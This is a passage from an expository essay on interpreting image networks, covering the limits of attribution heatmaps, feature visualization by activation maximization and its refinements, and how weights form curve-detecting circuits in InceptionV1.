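These replies weaken the test as a way of ranking methods. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. Failing the test is a reason to distrust a method, but passing it is weak evidence that the maps are right. Researchers still rely on the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of vision transformer, an image network that processes patches instead of using sliding filters, and treats the large change in the maps as a sign that they show what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' argument, noise would also pass the test.

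### What an attribution cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for methods that are complete and linear, a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that more of the feature would raise the score, though people often read it that way. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the cost-sharing idea mentioned above, are both complete and linear.

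The one-input example shows the problem. With a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal F(x) − F(x′). Compare three functions, each with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising x slightly at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| y = x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | y rises |
| y = 2x − ReLU(3x − 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | y falls |

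A person who sees only the attribution can't tell which of the three functions they have. Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both. So no rule for inferring local behaviour from the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

The theorem needs two further conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to behave in any chosen way near the input and differently elsewhere, which holds for ReLU networks of moderate size but not for linear models. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, since the gradient measures the effect of those changes. So the gradient misses the contribution of x at x = 2 in the first function,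 and integrated gradients can't distinguish the first function from the third. The two methods measure different things, and a heatmap doesn't indicate which one it shows.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might produce only well-behaved networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility by training ten small ConvNets on each of three image collections and trying to predict from attributions whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the pixel mattered at all. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, as were those from the gradient on images. On tables of data, simpler methods sometimes did much better.

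These experiments treated single pixels as features, but people usually read a heatmap by region, so the results may understate how useful heatmaps are in ordinary use. The experiments also left out occlusion and Grad-CAM, which the theorem doesn't cover because their scores need not sum to a particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing the model's behaviour without a heatmap by running it many times on altered inputs. In their example, settling whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

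*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit. It argues that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on a set of many models that fit the data about equally well, which Rudin calls a Rashomon set. The result may matter for images, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, but the paper's worked examples are decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression.

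### Where the network responded, and to what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would show which region mattered but not which property of that region. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM easily locates the cat in a photograph but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Their finer Guided Grad-CAM maps help by highlighting the stripes, but they don't settle whether the network responded to the stripes' colour or their spacing. The doctor and nurse maps have the same limitation. They covered the face and hair, and the researchers inferred a gender stereotype because they knew what else differs between the two groups of pictures.

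A highlighted region shows where the network found evidence but not what it detected there. People usually fill in that description without noticing, which is easy for a source tag and much harder for a patch of lung tissue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the two kinds of information separate from the start. They computed saliency maps for individual photographs, and they also applied activation maximization to a class score, which produces an image that isn't tied to any particular photograph. Later researchers have tried to combine the two, for instance with feature accentuation, which alters a real photograph to bring out what a unit responds to, or with attribution between hidden layers.

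For InceptionV1, Grad-CAM calculates how much each of 1,024 channels counts towards the label, then uses those weights to add the channels into a single map. The map no longer shows how much each channel contributed, and the method doesn't identify what any of them detects.

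## The case for feature visualization: what a unit responds to

Feature visualization is meant to show what each channel responds to, which Grad-CAM leaves out. It would describe each channel once, independently of any one photograph. Together, these descriptions would amount to the network's learned vocabulary, which people could use to interpret heatmaps, activations and weights.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced feature visualization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They wanted a way of "visualizing what a unit computes in an arbitrary layer of a deep network". The method had to produce an image, be efficient to compute, and work on many kinds of network. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe it as a way to find out "what a network — or parts of a network — are looking for" by generating examples. They applied it to every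 channel of InceptionV1.

### Why not just look at photographs?

An easier way to find out what a channel responds to is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep the ones that activate the channel most strongly, which researchers call dataset examples. Erhan and colleagues considered this method first but saw several problems. It is unclear how many photographs to keep or how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of each photograph causes the response, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

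*Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives the example of a channel for which the photographs that activate it most all show a dog and a tennis ball. The channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. More photographs from the same collection may not show which, because dogs and tennis balls tend to appear together in it.

A generated image starts as random noise, which contains neither a dog nor a ball. The procedure changes the pixels only in ways that raise the channel's activation. If the channel responds to the ball alone, nothing in the procedure favours adding a dog. This is the main argument for generating images, and *Feature Visualization* describes it as separating the things that cause a behaviour from the things that merely accompany the causes. Olah and colleagues make the same argument in *Zoom In* about neurons that detect curves. The images generated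 for these neurons reliably contain curves, and they take this as a causal link because everything in the image is there to make the neuron fire more.

Researchers can also generate images to study questions that they couldn't answer with a fixed collection, such as how a picture would have to change for a second neuron to fire as well. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, adds that researchers can control a generated image's content more closely than a photograph's, which helps them design experiments.

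A generated image shows one stimulus that is enough to make a unit fire. Other stimuli may also do so, and the unit may fire for a different reason on ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore check the generated image against photographs from the dataset, which can reveal a second kind of stimulus that the image missed.

### Climbing towards the strongest response

The usual algorithm is activation maximization. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives the image x. The goal is the image with the highest activation:

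x* = argmax f(x)

Nobody can try every image, so the algorithm climbs towards a good one. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and moves the image a small distance in that direction:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A saliency map displays the same gradient, but activation maximization uses it to change the image and then computes it again, often thousands of times. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, compare the process to training. Activation maximization updates the image instead of the weights, which stay fixed.

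A unit with two inputs and no ReLU shows what the algorithm finds. If its weights are w = (3, 4), its activation is 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the inputs can be any size, there is no best input, because doubling x doubles a positive activation. With the length of x fixed at 1, the activation equals the length of w, which is 5, times the cosine of the angle between x and w. It is highest when x and w point the same way, at x* = (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

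Gradient ascent gets there from any ordinary starting point. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds (0.3, 0.4) to x and then shrinks x back to length 1:

| Step | x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.29) | 4.04 |
| 2 | (0.88, 0.48) | 4.56 |
| 3 | (0.80, 0.60) | 4.80 |
| Limit | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

The input that activates a first-layer unit most is proportional to the unit's weights, so activation maximization reproduces the picture of the filter that researchers were already printing. Erhan and colleagues present the method as an extension of that practice to later layers. They fixed the length of the input vectors at the average length of the images in their dataset.

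Even here, the best patch depends on the constraint. When pixels could run from 0 to 10, the best patch for the edge-detecting neuron A had a black left column, a white right column and any middle column. With a fixed length instead, the left column becomes negative and the middle column has to be zero, because nonzero pixels there would use up length without increasing the activation.

If a ReLU unit outputs zero on the random starting image, its gradient is also zero and gradient ascent can't begin. Erhan and colleagues maximized the unit's value before the nonlinearity, which would avoid this.

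In deeper layers the activation is no longer a simple function of the pixels, so the search for an image that maximizes it may stop at a local maximum. Erhan and colleagues tested this by starting from nine random images for each unit. Their networks had three hidden layers, weren't convolutional, and were trained on handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture. With 20 × 20 patches, however, different starts led to different pictures. They suspected that the method had worked on the digits and smaller patches because those images were so simple.

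### What to maximize

The word "unit" leaves several choices open. *Feature Visualization* lists five objectives:

| Objective | What the algorithm maximizes |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer |
| Class logit | The score for one label before the softmax |
| Class probability | The score for one label after the softmax |

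Most images in the article use the channel objective. The layer objective is the one behind DeepDream, a 2015 program known for its dreamlike pictures. It squares the layer's activations, which favours those that are already large, so the image develops whatever the layer responds to.

To visualize whole classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer optimizing logits to optimizing probabilities. An image can raise the probability of "Labrador" by lowering the logits of other breeds, without looking any more like a Labrador. This is the usual explanation for why optimizing probabilities gives poorer images, but they aren't sure it is right. Optimizing through the softmax may just be harder. They also report that probabilities can work well when a strong learned model of photographs keeps the image realistic.

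### Why the plain method produces noise

On a network like InceptionV1, plain gradient ascent fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that still make the unit fire strongly. These patterns are high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Most of the content of a natural photograph is low-frequency, with brightness and colour changing gradually. The high-frequency patterns are closely related to adversarial examples.

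*Feature Visualization* attributes much of the problem to layers that skip positions. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two placements, while pixels 4 and 6 fall under one. If all the weights are equal, and the gradient arriving from the layer above is the same at every placement, pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as much gradient as their neighbours. Each optimization step then adds stripes one pixel wide. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand why the patterns form.

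### Ways to suppress the noise

Most later research on feature visualization has dealt with this noise. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new constraints because earlier pictures were hard to recognize.

The most direct remedy is to penalize high frequencies. The algorithm then maximizes f(x) − λR(x), where R measures how rough the image is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 1, 9, 1, 9 has a total variation of 24, while the row 1, 1, 9, 9 has only 8, so the penalty discourages fine stripes more than a single edge. But it still applies to the edge, and a penalty strong enough to remove the noise also softens real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect.

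Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so only patterns that still activate the unit after such changes keep growing. A unit with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 has an activation of 4 for an image row that matches them exactly. If the row shifts by one pixel, every product becomes negative and the ReLU gives zero. A unit with the weights −1, −1, 1, 1 also has an activation of 4 for a matching edge, but the activation only drops to 2 when the edge moves by one pixel.

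A learned prior is a stronger constraint. In one version, researchers first train a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. They then adjust those numbers instead of the pixels, so the search covers only images the generator can produce. Another version compares patches of the image with the nearest patches in a database of training photographs and penalizes the difference.

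*Feature Visualization* contributed a remedy that keeps the same objective but changes the coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. The program adjusts these amounts instead of the pixels, with a scaling that makes broad waves easier to change. It treats colours similarly, based on how colour values vary together in the training photographs. This general technique is called preconditioning.

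Two neighbouring pixels can show the effect. Their values can be written as x₁ = 4a + b and x₂ = 4a − b, so that a controls their shared brightness and b their contrast. If the gradient is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, an ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises x₁ by 0.03 and lowers x₂ by 0.01, which increases the contrast. The gradient is 4 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 8 for a and 3 + 1 = 4 for b. The same learning rate raises a by 0.08 and b by 0.04, so x₁ rises by 0.36 and x₂ by 0.28. Both steps raise the activation, but the step in a and b brightens the two pixels almost evenly.

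The change of coordinates alters the route the search takes, and so which peak it reaches, but not which images have the highest activation. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps favouring them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert weren't sure whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The activation was still rising slowly after very long runs, which fits the first view. But preconditioning reduced high-frequency patterns even when they turned off every other remedy, which fits the second.

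### The 2017 recipe

Most images in the article come from the same settings. The program ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts, with a learning rate of 0.05 in the colour-adjusted Fourier coordinates. At each step it applied these transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
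3. Scale it by a random choice of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The pictures become more complex in later layers. Koop's lecture slides, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reproduce the article's labels: edges in the first convolutional layer, textures in mixed3a, patterns in mixed4a, parts of objects in mixed4b and mixed4c, and objects in mixed4d and mixed4e. Zhu and Cangelosi saw a similar progression in MobileNet, a small ConvNet for phones. The images for the "ladybug" logit had red and black spots in all four networks they studied.

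The recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applied it to directions that stand for human concepts such as "boat" or "horse", after finding that optimization without the transformations often produced high-frequency artefacts.

### What comes from the network and what from the constraint

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. Optimizing without constraints produces adversarial noise. A search through real photographs, which contain accidental correlations, is at the other extreme. Learned priors come close to that extreme. They give the most realistic pictures, but a viewer may not be able to tell what came from the network and what came from the prior. If a unit responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs of animals might add the rest of the dog, and the picture would then mislead in the same way as the photographs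 of a dog with a tennis ball.

This trade-off weakens the causal argument. The claim that everything in the image is there to make the unit fire is strictly true only of the unconstrained method, whose images are unreadable. The transformations and coordinates in the 2017 recipe also influence the image, though they contain no information about dogs or balls. The claim does not hold for images made with a generator. The best case for feature visualization therefore rests on weak constraints that make an image readable without supplying its subject.

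An essay on the website of Explainable Intelligent Systems objects to weak constraints too. It argues that researchers kept the changes to the procedure that gave more intelligible pictures, so intelligible pictures are no evidence that the network is intelligible. It compares this to a psychologist who tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that worked. Such research is useful for exploring, but can't confirm a hypothesis. The essay adds that nobody has conclusively shown that networks make no use of high-frequency patterns in ordinary photographs. If they do, the procedure may remove part of what a unit responds to.

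The objection is strong against the general claim that networks are understandable, but weaker against comparisons between units, because the 2017 article used the same settings for nearly all of them. If one channel produces fur and another produces wheels, the difference almost certainly comes from the channels. Either channel might still respond to fine patterns that the settings suppress, so an image can correctly show that a channel responds to fur but miss other things it responds to.

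### Several images for one unit

A single generated image can also mislead because it is only one example. A search through photographs shows a variety of strong and weaker stimuli, but gradient ascent usually gives one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 143 in layer mixed4a, whose generated image contains two eyes and downward curves. Someone who saw only this image might conclude that the unit detects the top of a dog's head.

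To check such guesses, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generate several images together, with a diversity term that rewards them for differing from one another. For unit 143, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. If the unit responds mainly to fur, it should fire on fur without a head. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the unit.

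The diversity term has to define what counts as different, since otherwise the program could satisfy it by moving the same eye to another corner. The version in the article comes from style transfer. For each image, it builds a table called a Gram matrix with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = the sum over all positions of (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

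An entry in an image's table is large when two channels fire strongly at the same positions, wherever those positions are. The diversity term subtracts the cosine similarity between each pair of images' tables, which equals 1 when the tables have the same proportions.

Suppose a layer has a fur channel and an eye channel, and each image has only two positions. In the first image, the fur channel has an activation of 2 at both positions, and the eye channel has activations of 0 and 1. The table entries are 8 for fur with fur, 2 for fur with eye (counted twice) and 1 for eye with eye. Moving the eye to the other position changes none of these entries, so it earns no reward. For an image with the same fur and no eye, the table has one nonzero entry, 8. The similarity between the two tables is about 0.94, so the program gains a little by leaving the eye out of one image. It will do so only if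 the reward is at least as large as any drop in the unit's activation.

*Feature Visualization* warns that the reward for diversity may also add details the unit doesn't need, such as eyes, and may divide a unit's stimuli in unnatural ways. One unit in layer mixed5a responds to many kinds of ball, but the diverse images don't neatly separate footballs from golf balls. Methods that begin by grouping photographs separate them better. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, treat variety as the main result. They search for a set of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible, to learn which changes don't affect its response.

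### Fixing the mix of coarse and fine detail

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 recipe fails on modern architectures, no matter how many transformations are added. They generated images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, averaged the images' frequency content, and found far more fine detail than in real photographs. They didn't see this excess in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that the recipe's boost to broad waves stops working in very deep networks.

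Their method, MACO, separates each wave into its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests fall). It sets every magnitude to the average for ImageNet photographs and lets gradient ascent change only the phases. This choice was motivated by experiments showing that people recognize objects mainly from phase. It halves the number of values to adjust and leaves no penalty strength to tune. The only transformations MACO needs are random cropping and added noise. MACO also averages the gradients over the whole run to make a transparency map that hides the parts of the image that had little influence on the result.

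Fel and colleagues stress that MACO uses no learned model of photographs, so the content of its images still comes from the network under study. It does use a weak prior, because its Fourier magnitudes come from ImageNet. Every image it produces therefore has the same mix of coarse and fine detail, which probably suits a unit that responds to fur better than one that responds to plain blue sky.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) used MACO to generate one image for a group of neurons that contributed to a prediction by maximizing the sum of the neurons' activations.

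### Starting from a real photograph

An image that shows what a channel responds to in general may not explain why the channel fired on a particular photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the example of a photograph of an iguana that raises several of InceptionV1's logits. A heatmap shows where in the photograph the evidence for each label lies, but the standard feature visualization for each label looks nothing like the iguana.

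Feature accentuation begins gradient ascent from the photograph instead of from noise, and subtracts a penalty for moving too far from it:

activation of the chosen unit − λ × distance from the original photograph

The program measures distance between the network's activations in an intermediate layer, not between pixels, so that the network still processes the image much as it did the original. The whole image changes if λ is too small, and nothing visibly changes if it is too large. Measuring distance in pixels spreads faint patterns over the whole image, while measuring it in a very late layer lets objects appear that were not in the photograph. Earlier layers work best because the program then exaggerates details already in the photograph.

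How much accentuation changes a photograph is a poor guide to what the network detected in it. When the researchers accentuated the logits that the iguana photograph suppressed most, the image still changed a great deal, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus. A photograph that already suits the unit perfectly wouldn't change at all. The recommended solution is to show the changes only where an attribution map marks the photograph as important to the unit, on a scale shared across many photographs.

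### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a generated image until its activations in several layers have about the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximizing an activation. For a class, the reference images are photographs of that class. For an internal unit, they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer object that existing methods, including MACO, fill images with repeated patterns because each further copy adds to the activation.

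VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel's activations are 5, 1 and 3 in the generated image and 2, 0 and 9 in the reference image. Pairing the values by rank, largest with largest, gives the generated image the targets 9, 0 and 2. VITAL then changes the pixels to reduce the squared differences, which average 6 here. The comparison depends on how many reference activations there are of each size, not on their positions. An image packed with copies of one pattern would have too many high values, so the comparison discourages it.

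This change brings back the problem of accidental correlations. If the reference patches for a beak detector often contain grass, matching them would put grass in the picture. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it computes with layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that exposed the source tags in the horse photographs. VITAL depends on that method to separate causes from correlates. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that all current methods, including theirs, have trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes to generate an image for an internal unit.

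### A range of images instead of one

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no single best image can represent a unit. They look for a probability distribution over images that stays as close as possible to natural images while giving the unit a required average activation. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The solution has a simple form:

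q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image in nature, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how strongly activation counts. Suppose that there were only four possible images:

| Image | Activation | Share in nature | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Brown carpet | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Dog | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% |
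| Fine noise | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As β grows, the average activation rises from 0.12 on natural images to 0.63 and then 2.28, and dogs become common. The noise never appears, although unconstrained gradient ascent would produce it.

The same example illustrates Zhou and colleagues' objection to searching a dataset. If a researcher keeps all images with an activation above 0.9, nine-tenths of them will be carpet, which barely passes. If the cut-off rises to 1.1, all of them will be dogs. A small change in an arbitrary cut-off can therefore change what the unit appears to respond to. Zhou and colleagues also show that the penalty in gradient ascent implies a makeshift model of photographs, and that gradient ascent finds the single most probable image under this model, which may be very unlike a typical one.

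Nobody knows p(x) exactly, so the team uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. At each step, the gradient of the unit's activation is used to push the picture towards higher activation. The team compared this method with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model, at roughly equal activations. On one automatic measure of image quality, the new method scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42. This measure favours natural-looking pictures, so a method that samples from a model of photographs should do well on it whether or not it describes the feature correctly. Measuring how much the newer images help people requires experiments with human participants.

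Using a diffusion model brings back a strong learned prior, and again makes it hard to separate the prior's contribution from the network's. Zhou and colleagues concede that their images may lean towards natural-looking content and miss unnatural evidence that the network relies on. Their method is also slower than gradient ascent and uses more memory.

### Which units to visualize

All of these methods show what a chosen unit responds to, but not which units to choose. Some single neurons are poor choices, like the one in layer mixed4e that responds to both cats and cars. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in activation space often seem interpretable too, though less often than single neurons, and that researchers had almost no idea how to find the meaningful directions.

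One recent approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then visualize these features instead of neurons. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to such features, with a total variation penalty and random transformations similar to those in earlier methods.

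Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," and hoped it would become one building block among several. The open problems they listed were how to choose the most meaningful units, how to show all the facets of a feature, and how neurons interact.

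## The case for explaining how neurons work together

Even an accurate picture of every channel in InceptionV1 would not show whether the floppy-ear channel raised the score for "Labrador", or what that channel depends on. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pointed out this gap in 2018. Researchers have tried to fill it by generating images for several neurons at once, calculating how much the channels of one layer contributed to the next, and reading the weights between layers directly.

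### Two neurons in one image

Activation maximization can target a combination of neurons as easily as a single one. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron that responds to black and white images to one that responds to mosaics. Gradient ascent on the sum produced a black and white mosaic. They compare this to arithmetic on word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words), where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

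A small example shows what the search rewards. Suppose that only three images existed:

| Image | "Black and white" neuron | "Mosaic" neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white stripes | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Coloured mosaic | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Black and white mosaic | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The black and white mosaic has the highest sum. If the two neurons had conflicted and the mosaic had scored only 3 on each, the search would have ended on one of the other two images. A blended picture is therefore evidence that one image can make both neurons fire.

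The same researchers also interpolated between neurons, by maximizing a mixture of their activations a and b:

(1 − t) × a + t × b

As t rises from 0 to 1, the weight moves from one neuron to the other. In the example, the stripes score highest until t reaches 0.2, the black and white mosaic from 0.2 to 0.8, and the coloured mosaic after that. On a real network, each value of t needs its own image, and an object could easily appear in a different place in each. To help objects line up, the program includes a small reward for similar activations in lower layers, and the images share some of their parameters.

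Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had little idea how to choose meaningful directions, and they weren't sure that especially meaningful ones exist. Interpolation covers only a few directions, while hundreds interact in a real network. The researcher also picks the pair, so the black and white mosaic doesn't show that any later neuron adds those two activations together. If the next layer gives one a positive weight and the other a negative weight, their sum may play no part in the network's computation.

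### From one layer to the next

Attribution avoids this difficulty because it starts from what the network did on a particular photograph. To make the results readable, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* first builds semantic dictionaries, which pair each activation with a feature visualization of its channel. The pairs are sorted by activation size, so a reader sees a floppy ear and a snout instead of two channel numbers. The paper uses pictures rather than words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it.

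The team then estimated each channel's contribution to a class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score. Suppose the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.5 for "Labrador", so it contributes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. Suppose a channel for long shaggy fur has an activation of 3.0 and a gradient of −0.2, so it contributes 3.0 × (−0.2) = −0.6. The fur channel fires more strongly but counts against the label, which a semantic dictionary alone would not show.

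The target can also be a channel in a later layer. Clicking on a channel in the team's interface shows which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later channels it supported most, with a picture of each. The user can start from "Labrador", go back to the floppy-ear channel, and continue to the simpler shapes behind it. Unlike Grad-CAM, channel attribution keeps the channels separate and sums over positions, so it loses some information about where things are.

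These numbers are most reliable between neighbouring layers, where, leaving aside the ReLU, the gradient for each input is its weight. For the stripe detector from the first section, the two contributions of 19 and the bias of −20 add up to exactly 18, the neuron's activation. Across several layers the calculation is only an approximation, and the result can depend on the path along which one adds up the changes.

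Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, measured how good the approximation is. For 20 random class logits and every ImageNet validation photograph, they added up the contributions from one layer at a time and compared the total with the logit. In several networks the two correlated almost perfectly for most layers. The correlation dropped drastically when they started from the pixels, as heatmaps do. This supports attribution between hidden layers, though errors in individual channels' contributions can cancel and still give a correct total.

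Many channels slightly affect any one output, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that a person would need hours to go through them. The paper reduces the amount of information with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a layer's activations with a few groups of channels and positions that tend to be active together. The groups are easier to read, but each photograph needs its own.

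Activations and contributions change from one photograph to the next, but the weights stay the same. A researcher who could interpret the weights would have an explanation that applied to all photographs.

### Three claims about circuits

Olah and colleagues set out to read the weights in *Zoom In*, and based the project on three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can study them rigorously and understand them.
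- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously and understand. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, often with fewer than a dozen features.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks trained for different tasks. They call this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" offers its three claims as speculation and compares them to the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

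Universality has the least support. Olah and colleagues call their evidence for it anecdotal. They found a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on a dataset other than ImageNet. If universality holds, researchers could compile a catalogue of visual features that applies to many networks. Otherwise they would have to start again with each important model, though the findings about InceptionV1 would still be correct.

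Someone who knows what the neurons in two neighbouring layers respond to should be able to understand the weights between them. This idea motivates the claim about circuits, and the most thorough test of it concerns curves.

### How the network builds a curve detector

Layer mixed3b, one of InceptionV1's early layers, contains a family of ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding to a different orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the previous layer.

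A 5 × 5 grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. When the two have the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. A simplified version for arch-shaped curves, with invented numbers, looks like this:

```
0  0  0  0  0
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
1  0  0  0  1
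0  0  0  0  0
```

Suppose a large arch in a photograph gives the early detector an activation of 4 at each of the seven positions where the weight is 1, and the later neuron has a bias of −10. The total is 7 × 4 − 10 = 18, so the later neuron fires. A short curved scratch that activates the early detector at only one position gives 4 − 10 = −6, which the ReLU turns into zero. The later neuron detects a long curve by adding up the evidence for short curves along it.

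Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. In the example, the early detector for U-shaped curves has a weight of −1 at the same seven positions. On a busy texture where both early detectors have an activation of 4 along the path, the total is 28 − 28 − 10 = −10, so the later neuron does not activate. Without the negative weights, it would have an activation of 18, the same as for a clean arch.

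The other curve detectors in the family have similar weights, except that the pattern rotates with each neuron's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one curve detector understands most of what there is to know about the others. Olah and colleagues call this kind of symmetry equivariance, and say they had expected something much messier.

The researchers simplified the network when they interpreted its weights. InceptionV1 computes these connections with a 1 × 1 filter followed by a 5 × 5 one, and they multiplied the two together, ignoring the ReLU between them. They also focused on the large weights, and acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller ones.

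### What inhibition is for

The negative weights raise the general question of how a network keeps a unit from firing on the wrong images, which most tools for explaining neurons don't address. Hamblin and colleagues give the example of a banana detector, which is useless if it also fires on a duck's bill.

Hamblin and colleagues think the images that push a unit's total furthest below zero are misleading, because the ReLU turns −5 and −500 into the same zero, so making a negative total more negative has no effect on the rest of the network. The images are also hard to interpret. In InceptionV1's first layer they look like the strongest exciting images with the colours reversed, but in late layers the two seem unrelated. In an experiment with 15 features from each of three layers, people learned to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones in the first layer but not in the later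 ones.

Hamblin and colleagues look instead at maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. The following invented numbers, which leave out the bias, show why:

| Patch | Excitation | Inhibition | Activation | Activation without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 30 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Plain colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite curve | 2 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
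| Both curves | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The patch with the opposite curve inhibits the unit most, but the unit would barely fire on it even without the negative weights. Those weights make a large difference only to the unit's response to the patch with both curves.

To find real cases, the team computed the preceding layer's contributions to neuron 379 of mixed3b, a much-studied curve detector, and summed the positive and negative ones separately. In some tense images, a curve in one place excited the neuron and a differently oriented curve elsewhere inhibited it, which is easy to follow. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different channels, so a heatmap doesn't help. For these, the team used feature visualization to generate one image from the positive contributions and another from the negative ones.

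The method is less reliable in deep layers. Superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, can produce the same mixture of excitation and inhibition on images unrelated to the unit. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, many different units had the same tense images, as one would expect if superposition were common there.

### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

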